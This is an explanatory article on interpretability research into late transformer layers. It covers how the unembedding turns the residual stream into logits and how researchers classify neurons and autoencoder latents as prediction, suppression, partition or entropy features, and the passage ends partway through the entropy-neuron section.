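# Output-prediction features near the unembedding in late transformer layers

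## How the last layers produce a prediction, and how features there are measured

Language models generate text one token at a time. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns every entry a probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

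Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a transformer represent, usually by studying features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that track something a person can put into words. Researchers usually describe a feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and identifying what they share, such as "French text" or "numbers of people". Features that can be described this way are called input-side features. Near the end of the network, this method sometimes reveals little about a feature. Some of these features are easy to describe by which next tokens they make more or less likely, and they are called output-side features.

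A feature can have a good description of both kinds. The general character of the late layers is still an open question. A transformer takes in tokens and has to predict tokens, so its last features might be token-like again, each rarely active and tied to a few vocabulary entries. The last layers might instead rely on directions that are often active and shift the whole prediction.

### From the residual stream to a probability

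Suppose a text ends in "st", the first of the three tokens ("st", "rag" and "glers") that spell "stragglers" in the model's vocabulary. The model looks up "st" in an embedding matrix, W_E, and obtains a vector, which is 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2. Each layer then adds its output to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both take a linear projection of the stream as input and add their result back to it. Because layers only add to the stream, what layer 3 added is still in the sum at layer 30, unless a component in between has added its negative.

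Three operations turn the final residual vector x into a prediction. A normalization step first brings x to a standard scale. In GPT-2 this is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Google's Gemma 2 has RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. (Both also apply learned scales, which analysts usually fold into the next matrix.) That matrix is the unembedding, W_U. It has one row for each vocabulary token, and the dot product of a token's row with the normalized vector is the token's score, or logit. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which makes them probabilities. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the whole path in one line:

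p(next token | x) = Softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(x))

Softmax exponentiates the logits and then normalizes them, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7.

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix to look tokens up and to score them. A direction in the stream that lines up with the vector for "cat" may therefore be a remnant of "cat" in the input or a prediction that "cat" comes next. Models with untied embeddings use two separate matrices, and W_U need not undo W_E. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, so the logits are W_U W_E applied to the current token. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Their 2021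 paper also reports a principal component analysis of the two matrices together, which found some directions that both matrices use and others that only one uses. Each matrix mostly interacts with a rather small fraction of the stream's dimensions.

### Neurons, latents and superposition

The feed-forward part of a layer consists of neurons. In the notation of Gurnee and colleagues its output is

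MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. Every neuron has one row of W_in and one column of W_out. The row, w_in, determines which inputs make the neuron active. The neuron's activation, a single number, then multiplies the column, w_out, and the product joins the residual stream.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward units of study. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations in the hope of finding better ones. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, define it by two equations:

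f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The vector f(x) has far more entries than x, 16,384 or 32,768 in one of their experiments. Training reduces the squared distance between x̂ and x while limiting how many entries of f(x) are above zero at once. Each entry is called a latent. Like a neuron, a latent has a vector it reads with (the encoder vector, its row of W_enc) and one it writes with (the decoder vector, its column of W_dec). But while the model itself adds a neuron's w_out to the stream, a latent's decoder vector is only part of an outside approximation of the stream, which has some error.

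Requiring that few latents be active at once fits the superposition hypothesis about how models store features. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues (2021) estimate that halfway through a fifty-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers so far already outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one. According to the hypothesis, as *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sketches it, models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving features directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Two such features interfere with each other only when both are active. If each is active on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the other, they interfere on 0.01 per cent of tokens; if each is active on 30 per cent, they interfere on 9 per cent. Many features can therefore share few dimensions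 as long as few of them are active together, and a feature that is active much of the time interferes with the others more often.

### How often, and over how many tokens

The density of a feature is the share of text tokens on which it is active. A latent is active when its value is above zero, and Sun and colleagues call it dense when its density exceeds 0.1. For GPT-2's neurons, "active" has to be defined by convention, because their activation function, GeLU, is a smooth curve that is hardly ever exactly zero. Gurnee and colleagues use the share of activations greater than zero, so a barely positive value counts as much as a very large one. Neuron and latent densities are therefore only roughly comparable.

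Vocabulary concentration describes whether a feature's effect on the logits falls on a few tokens or is spread over many. It is not tied to density. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) writes a neuron's contribution to the logit of a token w as m · (e_w · v), where m is the neuron's activation, e_w is the token's row in the unembedding and v is the neuron's output vector. The static score e_w · v depends on the token but not on the text, while the dynamic coefficient m changes with the text and multiplies every token's score equally. Concentration therefore depends only on the static scores, and density only on the coefficient.

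A feature can be rare or frequent, and narrow or broad in the tokens it affects, in any combination. In the final layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues list a rare and fairly narrow latent. It is active on 0.6 per cent of tokens, and its strongest effects fall mostly on tokens that begin with "br", such as "Br", "BR" and "bra". Another latent in the same layer is frequent and broad. It is active on 16 per cent of tokens and acts on tokens that begin with R, a much larger set. Elhage and colleagues describe a rare and broad neuron in a one-layer model. It is active on base64, a way of writing binary data as strings of letters and digits, where it raises the scores of many odd mixed-case fragments and lowers those of ordinary English words. They give no firing rate, but base64 must be a small part of most text. The frequent and narrow case needs an invented example, such as a latent that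 is active on a third of all positions, raises the logit of the comma, and leaves the logits of the other 50,256 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary unchanged.

"Narrow" and "broad" are matters of degree. The set of tokens beginning with R is broad compared with the set beginning with "br", but narrow compared with the set beginning with a space, which makes up about two thirds of GPT-2's vocabulary.

The word "sparse" is used for both properties, which causes confusion. In "sparse autoencoder" it refers to density, meaning that few latents are active at any one position. When someone asks whether late layers return to sparse, token-like features, it may equally mean that each feature affects few vocabulary entries. Gurnee and colleagues also use "activation sparsity" for the fraction of activations above zero, which rises as a neuron becomes less sparse in the ordinary sense. The central question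 therefore contains two questions that could have different answers, whether features near the output fire on fewer tokens of text and whether each of them affects fewer tokens in the vocabulary.

### The direct logit effect

To find which tokens' logits a feature raises, researchers multiply W_U by the feature's output vector, which is w_out for a neuron and the decoder vector for a latent. The product gives the feature's direct effect on each vocabulary token's logit per unit of activation.

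In a toy model, the residual stream has three dimensions and the vocabulary has four tokens. Two are word fragments ("rag" and "app"), and two are words with a leading space (" the" and " of"). Feature A writes the vector (1, 0, 0), and feature B writes (0, 1, 0).

| Token | Row of W_U | Direct effect of A | Direct effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rag" | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| "app" | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
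| " the" | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| " of" | (0, −1, −1) | 0 | −1 |

A is narrow, since it moves one token. B is broad: it moves all four, the fragments up and the words down.

Tens of thousands of tokens are too many to judge by eye, so researchers summarize the column of effects with statistics. Gurnee and colleagues use kurtosis, skew and variance. Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution lies in its tails, and is 3 for a normal curve. If a feature moved only one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the kurtosis of its effects would be about 50,000. If it pushed half the vocabulary up and half down by equal amounts, as B does, the kurtosis would be 1, the lowest possible value. Skew is positive when the feature mainly raises a few tokens and negative when it mainly lowers a few. Variance measures the overall size of the effects, which does not affect kurtosis. *Understanding SAE Features with the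 Logit Lens* (2024), an informal research post, applies the same statistics to SAE latents in GPT-2 small. Sun and colleagues test their letter latents differently. They take the hundred tokens that a latent raises most and the hundred it lowers most, and require that at least 90 out of a hundred share an initial character. This shows that the most affected tokens are coherent, but not how many other tokens move as well.

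The direct effect is most trustworthy for neurons in the last layer, because only the normalization and W_U come after them, so they have no other route to the prediction. Attention in that layer does have another route, since it also feeds the layer's neurons. A neuron in an earlier layer also changes what all later layers receive, and they may amplify, transform or cancel its output. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of cancellation in 2021, with some neurons and attention heads reading what an earlier layer wrote and adding its negative. The 2024 post, which analysed latents from layer 8 of a twelve-layer model, lists among its limitations that the direct contribution is only part of a feature's effect.

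One latent from that post also illustrates the ambiguity of tied embeddings. It raises the scores of common girls' names, but it is also active *on* girls' names, especially strongly on the second half of a name that the tokenizer has split, as in "Car" and "ole". The direct effect alone is not enough to determine whether the latent predicts a name or represents the one that just appeared.

Even in the last layer, the direct effect leaves out the normalization. In the toy model, if the stream is (1, 1, 1) before feature A becomes active, its root mean square is 1 and RMSNorm leaves it unchanged. When A becomes active with strength 4, the stream becomes (5, 1, 1). Its root mean square is now 3, so normalization divides every coordinate by 3.

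| Token | Logit without A | With A, by the direct effect | With A, after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rag" | 3 | 11 | 3.67 |
| "app" | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| " the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| " of" | −2 | −2 | −0.67 |

The direct effect identifies the right token but gives the wrong size for the change. Going by the direct effect, the probability of "rag" should rise from 70 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent, but it rises only to 92 per cent. The probability of " of" more than doubles, from 0.5 to 1.2 per cent, although A's direct effect on it is zero. The example exaggerates the effect of normalization, because A dominates a stream of three numbers and a single feature rarely dominates a stream of thousands. Geva and colleagues leave normalization out of their formulas but report checking that their findings hold when it is included. However, Gurnee and colleagues found final-layer neurons that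 act almost entirely through normalization's rescaling of the stream, because they write into directions that W_U maps close to zero (its quasi-null space).

### Where the question comes from

The practice of scoring internal vectors with W_U goes back to *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. GPT-2 applies its final normalization and unembedding once, at the end, but nostalgebraist applied them after every layer and called this the logit lens. It showed that the middle layers already gave sensible predictions. After the words "model with 175", from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, an intermediate layer's top prediction was "million" and the final layer's was a comma. The actual next word was "billion".

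nostalgebraist had expected a U shape, in which early layers look like the input, late layers look like the output, and one view gives way to the other somewhere in the middle. The plots did not show it. After the very first layer the stream looked more like the eventual output than like the input, and from there it approached the output smoothly. An addendum softened this. Commenters pointed out that the measure behind the plots, KL divergence, is not a true distance, and when nostalgebraist ranked the input token at each later layer it often stood in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, low but well above the bottom. Part of the input was still there.

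*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions for two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, layers may represent the same feature in different ways. This drift is another reason to trust the projection most at the end of the network, where the model itself applies W_U.

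Geva and colleagues applied the lens to single neurons instead of the whole stream. They drew ten output vectors at random from each layer of two models, GPT-2 and a sixteen-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and projected each onto the vocabulary. Graduate students then looked for patterns among the 30 highest-scoring tokens, counting only patterns that covered at least four tokens. In GPT-2 the students could assign 37 per cent of the top tokens to some concept, against 16 per cent for random vectors with matching statistics. In the Wikipedia model the figures were 55 and 23 per cent. Interpretable vectors appeared at every depth, and Geva and colleagues interpreted them as representing general concepts ("breakfast", "pronouns") more than particular tokens. On that reading, late layers are not especially token-like. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a list of 30 top tokens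 doesn't show how many other tokens a vector affects.

Across most of the network, the strongest neurons tended to raise the score of the current top token, but in the last two or three layers some of them lowered it sharply. Geva and colleagues traced these extreme effects to under 2 per cent of the vectors in each model. Some of these vectors, spread over all layers, promote common words, while others, in the upper layers, promote tokens that are rarely correct.

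The idea that late layers convert internal representations back into tokens comes from Elhage and colleagues in 2022. They built transformers with a new activation function, the softmax linear unit, which leaves a single large activation almost intact and shrinks the small ones beside it. With this function, the share of neurons that looked interpretable on quick inspection rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 per cent in the largest model, which had 64. Browsing through models of 16 to 64 layers, they found early neurons that assemble words from fragments, such as one that is active on "ing" when "Trend" precedes it. Middle layers held more abstract features. In the last layers, they found neurons that help turn words back into fragments. One is active on "st" and raises the score of "rag", helping to spell "stragglers"; another is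 active on "n" and raises the score of "app", for "nappies". Elhage and colleagues call the early process de-tokenization and the late one re-tokenization. A re-tokenization neuron works like an extra vocabulary entry that is available only after the right beginning, and it can be clearly described both by the tokens it responds to and by the tokens it promotes.

They presented the scheme as very preliminary, having chosen the examples while exploring, without a systematic count or a comparison to ordinary transformers. They later added a note that a neuron's strongest activations are less informative about its general behaviour than they had hoped. The "st" neuron shows that narrow, token-like neurons exist in late layers, but it was still unknown how common they are there.

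## Neurons and latents that raise or lower the scores of a set of tokens

The "st" neuron was one example found by browsing. To find out how common such neurons are, researchers need a rule that sorts every neuron in a model by its output. Gurnee and colleagues supplied one in January 2024 while studying a different question, whether separately trained models end up with the same neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seeds. Each copy has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. They ran the copies on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and correlated the activations of every neuron in the first copy with those of every neuron in the other four. With so many pairs, some neurons will match by chance, so they subtracted a baseline, which is the best correlation a neuron reaches after the other copy's layer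 is randomly rotated. In the first copy, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5 on average. They call these universal neurons. The share is similar in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and about 4 per cent in GPT-2 small.

Many universal neurons in the first layers are input-side features, such as neurons that activate on a single word. To label neurons automatically, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred tests that each check tokens for a property, such as being in capitals or containing a digit. They applied the tests first to the text that activates a neuron and then to the neuron's direct logit effect, W_U · w_out, where they found three patterns.

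A prediction neuron raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged. For example, one raises the logits of integers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. A suppression neuron instead lowers the logits of a coherent set, such as tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A partition neuron shifts the logits of most of the vocabulary. One such neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest, which amounts to predicting that a new word comes next. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers fit one of these three patterns.

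### Finding the patterns from the weights alone

The tests work only for properties that someone thought of in advance. The patterns can also be detected without labels, from the distribution of a neuron's effects across tokens. Gurnee and colleagues take the cosine between w_out and each token's row of W_U, which removes the effect of vector length, and compute the moments of the 50,257 values. High kurtosis with positive skew indicates a prediction neuron, high kurtosis with negative skew indicates a suppression neuron, and high variance indicates a partition neuron.

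An invented example shows why this works and where it can fail. Suppose a neuron's effects on the tokens in a large vocabulary are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the moments after adding a constant to the effects on some of the tokens. In a vocabulary of 50,000, 350 tokens is 0.7 per cent, and it is about the number of years between 1700 and 2050.

| Change to the normal curve | Kurtosis | Skew | Variance |
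|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 350 tokens up by 10 | 26 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 350 tokens down by 10 | 26 | −3.1 | 1.7 |
| 350 tokens up by 5 | 6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Two thirds of all tokens up by 4 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 4.6 |

Moving 350 tokens by 10 gives the signature of a prediction or suppression neuron. Moving two thirds of the vocabulary gives the large variance of a partition neuron, with a kurtosis below that of a normal curve. But if the 350 tokens rise by only 5, the kurtosis drops to 6, below the cut-off of 10 that Gurnee and colleagues use when they compare skews. Kurtosis therefore depends on both how few tokens a neuron moves and how far they stand out from the rest. A high value is good evidence that a neuron is narrow, but a low value doesn't show that it is broad, because it may act weakly on a small set. Variance is ambiguous too. If the 350 tokens rose by 25, the variance would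 be 5.3, higher than the partition neuron's, although the neuron would still be narrow.

Later work suggests that high kurtosis tends to go with a meaning that people can recognize. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) examined neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that an earlier study had identified as each encoding one concept. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95 per cent in OLMo. The comparison is partly circular, since these neurons were notable for their coherent lists of promoted tokens. But removing them also made the models worse at producing knowledge about the concepts, so the coherence is more than a pattern in the weights.

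### Promotion after the halfway point, suppression at the end

Gurnee and colleagues computed the moments for every neuron in all five copies of GPT-2 medium. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the network until the very end, where suppression neurons suddenly far outnumber them. The pattern is nearly the same in every copy.

Tied embeddings could explain this result, since some of these GPT-2 neurons may represent tokens already in the text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which don't tie their embeddings and have between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same. Geva and colleagues had described feed-forward layers as building predictions by promoting concepts. Gurnee and colleagues propose amending this to say that *late* feed-forward layers both promote and suppress concepts,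 with most of the suppression coming last.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to eleven models by adding Microsoft's Phi family. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint of the network, peak about 85 per cent of the way through and then decline, while suppression neurons are densest in the final layers. In the Phi models, prediction neurons reach nearly 15 per cent of a layer and suppression neurons 25 per cent, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

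Lad and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure how far each layer's provisional prediction is from the final one. The distance hardly shrinks in the first half of the network and starts to fall quickly where prediction neurons become common. This change is more abrupt than the smooth convergence nostalgebraist saw in 2020. However, the link between prediction neurons and convergence is only a correlation. In the last tenth of the layers, the predictions keep converging, in some models even faster, while prediction neurons become rarer, so something else must also contribute there.

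Suppression neurons are one candidate, but their effect on the prediction can go either way. Lowering unlikely tokens concentrates the probability on the favourite, while lowering the favourite spreads it out. Lad and colleagues call the last stage "residual sharpening", yet in some Pythia models the provisional prediction becomes *less* certain in the final layers, which fits a correction of overconfidence better than sharpening. (Some final-layer neurons change the model's confidence without favouring any tokens, and the kurtosis test is not built to find them.)

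In an ordinary transformer, the latest layers are also the closest to the output. This is not always true in looped models, which run one block of layers several times and then run a closing block, called the coda, once. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that in most such models, the prediction and suppression neurons are in the coda. One model, Ouro, also has them in the repeated block, so its residual stream moves towards output tokens during each pass, and the first layers of the next pass have to convert it back.

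### Why a suppression neuron is active before the tokens it suppresses

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a set of tokens such as years, are, surprisingly, active far more often when the next token belongs to that set. They attribute this to the neurons responding to contexts in which a token from the set is plausible but not certain.

An example with invented numbers shows that this is consistent. Suppose that 2 per cent of positions follow phrases like "published in", and that a year comes next at 30 per cent of them. Elsewhere, a year comes next at one position in a thousand. A neuron that is active after exactly those phrases will be active before 86 per cent of all years but only 1.4 per cent of other tokens. It is about sixty times as likely to be active before a year as before another token, but no year follows 70 per cent of the positions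 where it is active. If the earlier layers had raised the probability of a year after these phrases to 45 per cent, the neuron could correct it to 30 per cent by lowering the logits of years by 0.65. Where a year is implausible, years already have very low logits, and lowering them further would barely improve the prediction.

GPT-2 medium has several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for the same class of tokens, including years. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence for an ensemble hypothesis, in which each neuron makes an imperfect estimate of whether a year comes next, and the combined estimate is more reliable and better calibrated than any single one because the neurons' errors are partly independent. If nine neurons had fully independent errors of equal size, the typical error of their average would be a third of a single neuron's. Real neurons can't be that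 independent, since they all work from the same residual stream, but Gurnee and colleagues found very few with nearly identical weights, even among neurons that respond to the same word.

Lad and colleagues tested the idea on the ending "-ing". They collected 24-token passages, half of which were followed by a token ending in "ing", and recorded the activations of 32 very active prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on these activations alone to predict whether the next token ended in "ing". Some probes that used a single suppression neuron did about as well as the model itself. Every probe that combined several neurons did better than every single-neuron probe, and probes that combined prediction neurons beat the model's average accuracy.

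This shows that the neurons carry different information about "-ing", as the ensemble hypothesis requires. It is weaker evidence that the model combines them the way the probe does, because a linear probe usually improves with more non-redundant inputs, wherever they come from. The probe's advantage over the model is also less meaningful than it seems, because the probe makes a yes-or-no prediction while the model has to choose among some 50,000 tokens.

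### How often these neurons are active

Gurnee and colleagues measured how often neurons are active, as the share of their activations that are positive, in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. They found that universal neurons are active less often than other neurons in the same layer because their input bias b_in is usually large and negative, which keeps the input to the activation function mostly well below zero. A normally distributed input with a mean two standard deviations below zero would be positive 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with half the time if the mean were zero.

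The distribution is close to normal for most neurons but strongly skewed for universal neurons, with many negative values and a few very large positive ones. A detector for one specific thing should have this kind of distribution, since it stays inactive on nearly all text and responds strongly when the thing appears. Nearly all the late universal neurons are prediction, suppression or partition neurons, so at least these output-side neurons activate more sparsely over text than their neighbours.

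The comparison is within layers, though, and does not show whether late neurons are active less often than early ones. In these three models, the neurons that are active most of the time are mainly in the first quarter of the network (the first six layers in GPT-2 medium), which suggests that late layers do not generally work with dense neurons. These dense neurons are rarely universal, and nearly all of them have input and output vectors that point in almost opposite directions. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they can't fully explain.

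This leaves open how the average neuron's density changes across layers. Lad and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which activations go from sparse to dense around the middle of the network. The findings are compatible, because a layer's average density can rise without any of its neurons being active nearly all the time. So the evidence rules out only the simple rule that the densest neurons come last, and only for small models with an older design.

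### The same statistics for autoencoder latents

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin, March 2024) uses latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, two thirds of the way through the model. At the same relative depth in GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons are becoming common and suppression neurons do not yet outnumber them.

For most latents, the logit effects look roughly like a normal curve with some outliers, which are often related tokens. For instance, one latent raises the logits of words related to statistics. Bloom and Lin also describe four less typical groups.

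| Group of latents | Shape of the logit effects | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | Wide spread, low kurtosis, often two humps | Tokens with or without a leading space or capital |
| Prediction | Strong positive skew, medium spread | Digits, words in capitals, verbs of one form |
| Suppression | Negative skew, low kurtosis | Sets defined by leading spaces or capitals, in narrower contexts |
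| Local context | High kurtosis, small spread | Closing brackets and closing quotation marks |

The latent categories take their names from the neuron categories, but the definitions have changed. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis by definition, while suppression latents have low kurtosis, and Bloom doubts that there is a clear boundary between suppression latents and partition latents. A count of suppression neurons would therefore not be comparable with a count of suppression latents. Local-context latents have the narrowest effects of the latents.

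Bloom and Lin then tested directly which tokens a latent acts on. They borrowed a method from biology, used to check whether a known group of genes is unusually active in, say, cancer cells. They first made sets of tokens, such as the 33,135 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary that start with a space, the 2,775 in capitals, or the 1,873 that a grammar tool labels as verbs in "-ing". For each latent, they ranked the vocabulary by logit effect and went down the list from the top, adding to a running total at every token in a given set and subtracting at every other token. If the set is concentrated near the top, the total climbs high before it falls back.

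In a simple version with ten tokens, three of which are in the set, each member adds 1/3 to the running total and each non-member subtracts 1/7, so the total ends at zero. The total peaks at 0.86 if the members rank first, second and fourth, but at only 0.24 if they rank second, fifth and ninth. This score depends on where every member of the set ranks, unlike a list of the most promoted tokens.

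A latent's most promoted tokens can make it look narrower than it is. Latent 89 most promotes pairs of capital letters after a space, but the test showed that it raises the scores of many kinds of capitalized tokens. It also seems to improve the model's predictions just before longer words in capitals. A latent for verbs ending in "-ing" had the highest score. Its few apparent failures, such as "Viking" and "String", occurred because the grammar tool had wrongly classed them as verbs.

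High scores can also mislead. One latent scored well for both past-tense verbs and past participles, but these sets overlap because many English verbs use the same form for both. Another scored well for boys' names and poorly for girls' names, but "promotes boys' names" would have been a poor description of it. It also promoted "Mr", suppressed words connected with women the most, and was often active on punctuation after "he" or "his".

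The post cannot establish how common any of these latents are, because Bloom and Lin give no proportions or exact thresholds and didn't study other layers in detail. They ran the enrichment test only on the 5,000 latents with the highest skew, which excludes the suppression latents. They also didn't apply the usual correction for false positives among thousands of comparisons. The limits of direct effects and tied embeddings also apply to the scores. The post does show that latents, like neurons, can promote and suppress sets of tokens. It doesn't compare how often the latents in each group are active, so it provides no evidence on whether output-side latents are sparse over text.

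### Gated neurons

GPT-2 and Pythia have an older kind of feed-forward layer. Llama, Gemma, OLMo and most other recent models use gated neurons, which have two reading vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation as

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where x is the normalized residual stream. Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron is active, but the second factor can have either sign. When it is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream, and all its logit effects are reversed.

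In the moment test, kurtosis still shows that a gated neuron acts on few tokens, but positive skew no longer shows that it promotes them, because changing the sign of both w_in and w_out turns positive skew negative without changing the neuron's behaviour. To work around this, Gerstner and Schütze multiply the skew by the cosine between w_in and w_gate, which hints at the activation's usual sign, though they don't consider this hint very reliable.

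They applied the method to OLMo-7B, an open model with 352,256 neurons in 32 layers, and counted 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons. Both kinds occur mostly in the final layers, as in GPT-2. Together they make up only 0.5 per cent of all neurons, but the cut-off is very strict, at a kurtosis of 234. To reach it, a neuron that moved some tokens equally and had no effect on the others could move at most about 210 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000. At the cut-off of 10 from the GPT-2 work, it could move about 4,200. The gap between OLMo's half a per cent and the much higher densities in Phi therefore can't be taken as a difference between the models. (Gerstner and Schütze also list 1,000 partition neurons, but they fixed that number in advance.)

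Gerstner and Schütze give six examples of gated output-side neurons from the last layers. One promotes "review" when the residual stream already points towards "review", for instance at the line break after an e-book's description. Another promotes "there" after "here or". A neuron in layer 30 promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses "when" if it is positive, so it's a prediction neuron in some contexts and a suppression neuron in others. They chose these neurons because they were easy to interpret, and they warn that others may not be.

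Gerstner and Schütze's main result comes from comparing what neurons read with what they write in twelve gated models. In the early and middle layers, neurons tend to write something similar to what w_in reads. In the last few layers, they tend to write the opposite, which removes part of what is already in the residual stream. In GPT-2, the neurons that write the opposite of what they read are mostly early, and they are also the ones that are active nearly all the time. If such neurons are also active that often in gated models, the most frequently active neurons there could be late. Gerstner and Schütze worked mainly from weights and did not compare firing rates across layers, so the evidence that late neurons are not the most frequently active comes from GPT-2 and a small Pythia model, and may not carry over to current designs.

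Avrahamy and colleagues argue that many of the low-kurtosis majority of neurons also combine several narrow directions, so a neuron that looks broad may be several narrow features in one. Their method rotates a neuron's weight vector slightly, in whatever way raises its kurtosis most, records the tokens that stand out, masks them and starts again, fifty times per vector. This search will find directions with higher kurtosis whether or not they describe the neuron's behaviour, so the researchers tested the directions separately. They had a language model describe each direction and write texts that fit the description. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, these texts activated the neuron more than unrelated ones did for about 71 per cent of directions, against 25 per cent for a random baseline. That test covered only the gate vector, which reads the neuron's input. In other tests, removing one direction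 from a neuron selectively reduced its promotion of the matching concept.

### When the neurons appear in training

Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked the kurtosis of neurons during the training of OLMo-2 7B. It rose sharply early on and became concentrated in the middle and final layers. The model therefore learns neurons with narrow effects, rather than having them as a by-product of how token vectors are arranged in W_U.

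In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) did something similar for "universal" neurons, which recur across models. They compared five copies of GPT-2 small on 5 million tokens of text, using checkpoints a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. Universal neurons made up 4.7, 5.6 and 5.7 per cent of the total at the three checkpoints. Most of the growth must have come before the first checkpoint, so the study provides little evidence about how these neurons form. In the last two of the twelve layers, more than 90 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the later checkpoint, a higher rate than in the middle layers.

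Nandan and colleagues selected neurons by their activations and didn't look at which tokens the neurons promote. If late universal neurons in GPT-2 small are mostly prediction and suppression neurons, as they are in GPT-2 medium, these neurons are among the most stable in the network.

When Nandan and colleagues set the universal neurons of one layer at a time to zero, the predictions changed far more for the first layer than for any later one, including the late layers discussed here. This fits the ensemble hypothesis, in which other neurons can partly compensate for the missing ones. A simpler explanation is that every later layer depends on the first layer's output, while the last layer affects almost nothing except the model's output. The paper also reports that zeroing all the *non*-universal neurons has a minimal effect. That would mean GPT-2 small works almost normally without 94 per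 cent of its feed-forward neurons, which is hard to believe, so the comparison needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

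## Final-layer neurons that adjust confidence without choosing a token

Prediction, suppression and partition neurons all raise some logits relative to others. The last layer also contains a few neurons that barely do this, but Gurnee and colleagues noticed that increasing their activations still changes how confident the model is. They named these entropy neurons. The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p ln p, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and about 10.8 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms) when all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are equally likely.

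These neurons have unusually large output weights, yet W_U turns their output vectors into almost the same number for every token, which barely changes the probabilities directly. The large weights suggest that the neurons matter, because weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a large weight survives only if it keeps improving the predictions. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, traced the neurons' influence to the final normalization.

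### How a longer vector makes the model less confident

A neuron's output in the quasi-null space of W_U barely changes any logit directly, but it can make the residual vector longer. The final normalization then divides the whole stream, including the part that W_U maps to logits, by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together.

Suppose that three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and that an entropy neuron doubles the length of the stream.

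| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 |

The ranking is unchanged, but the entropy rises from about 0.44 to 0.83 nats. The model still gives A the highest probability, though a lower one than before.

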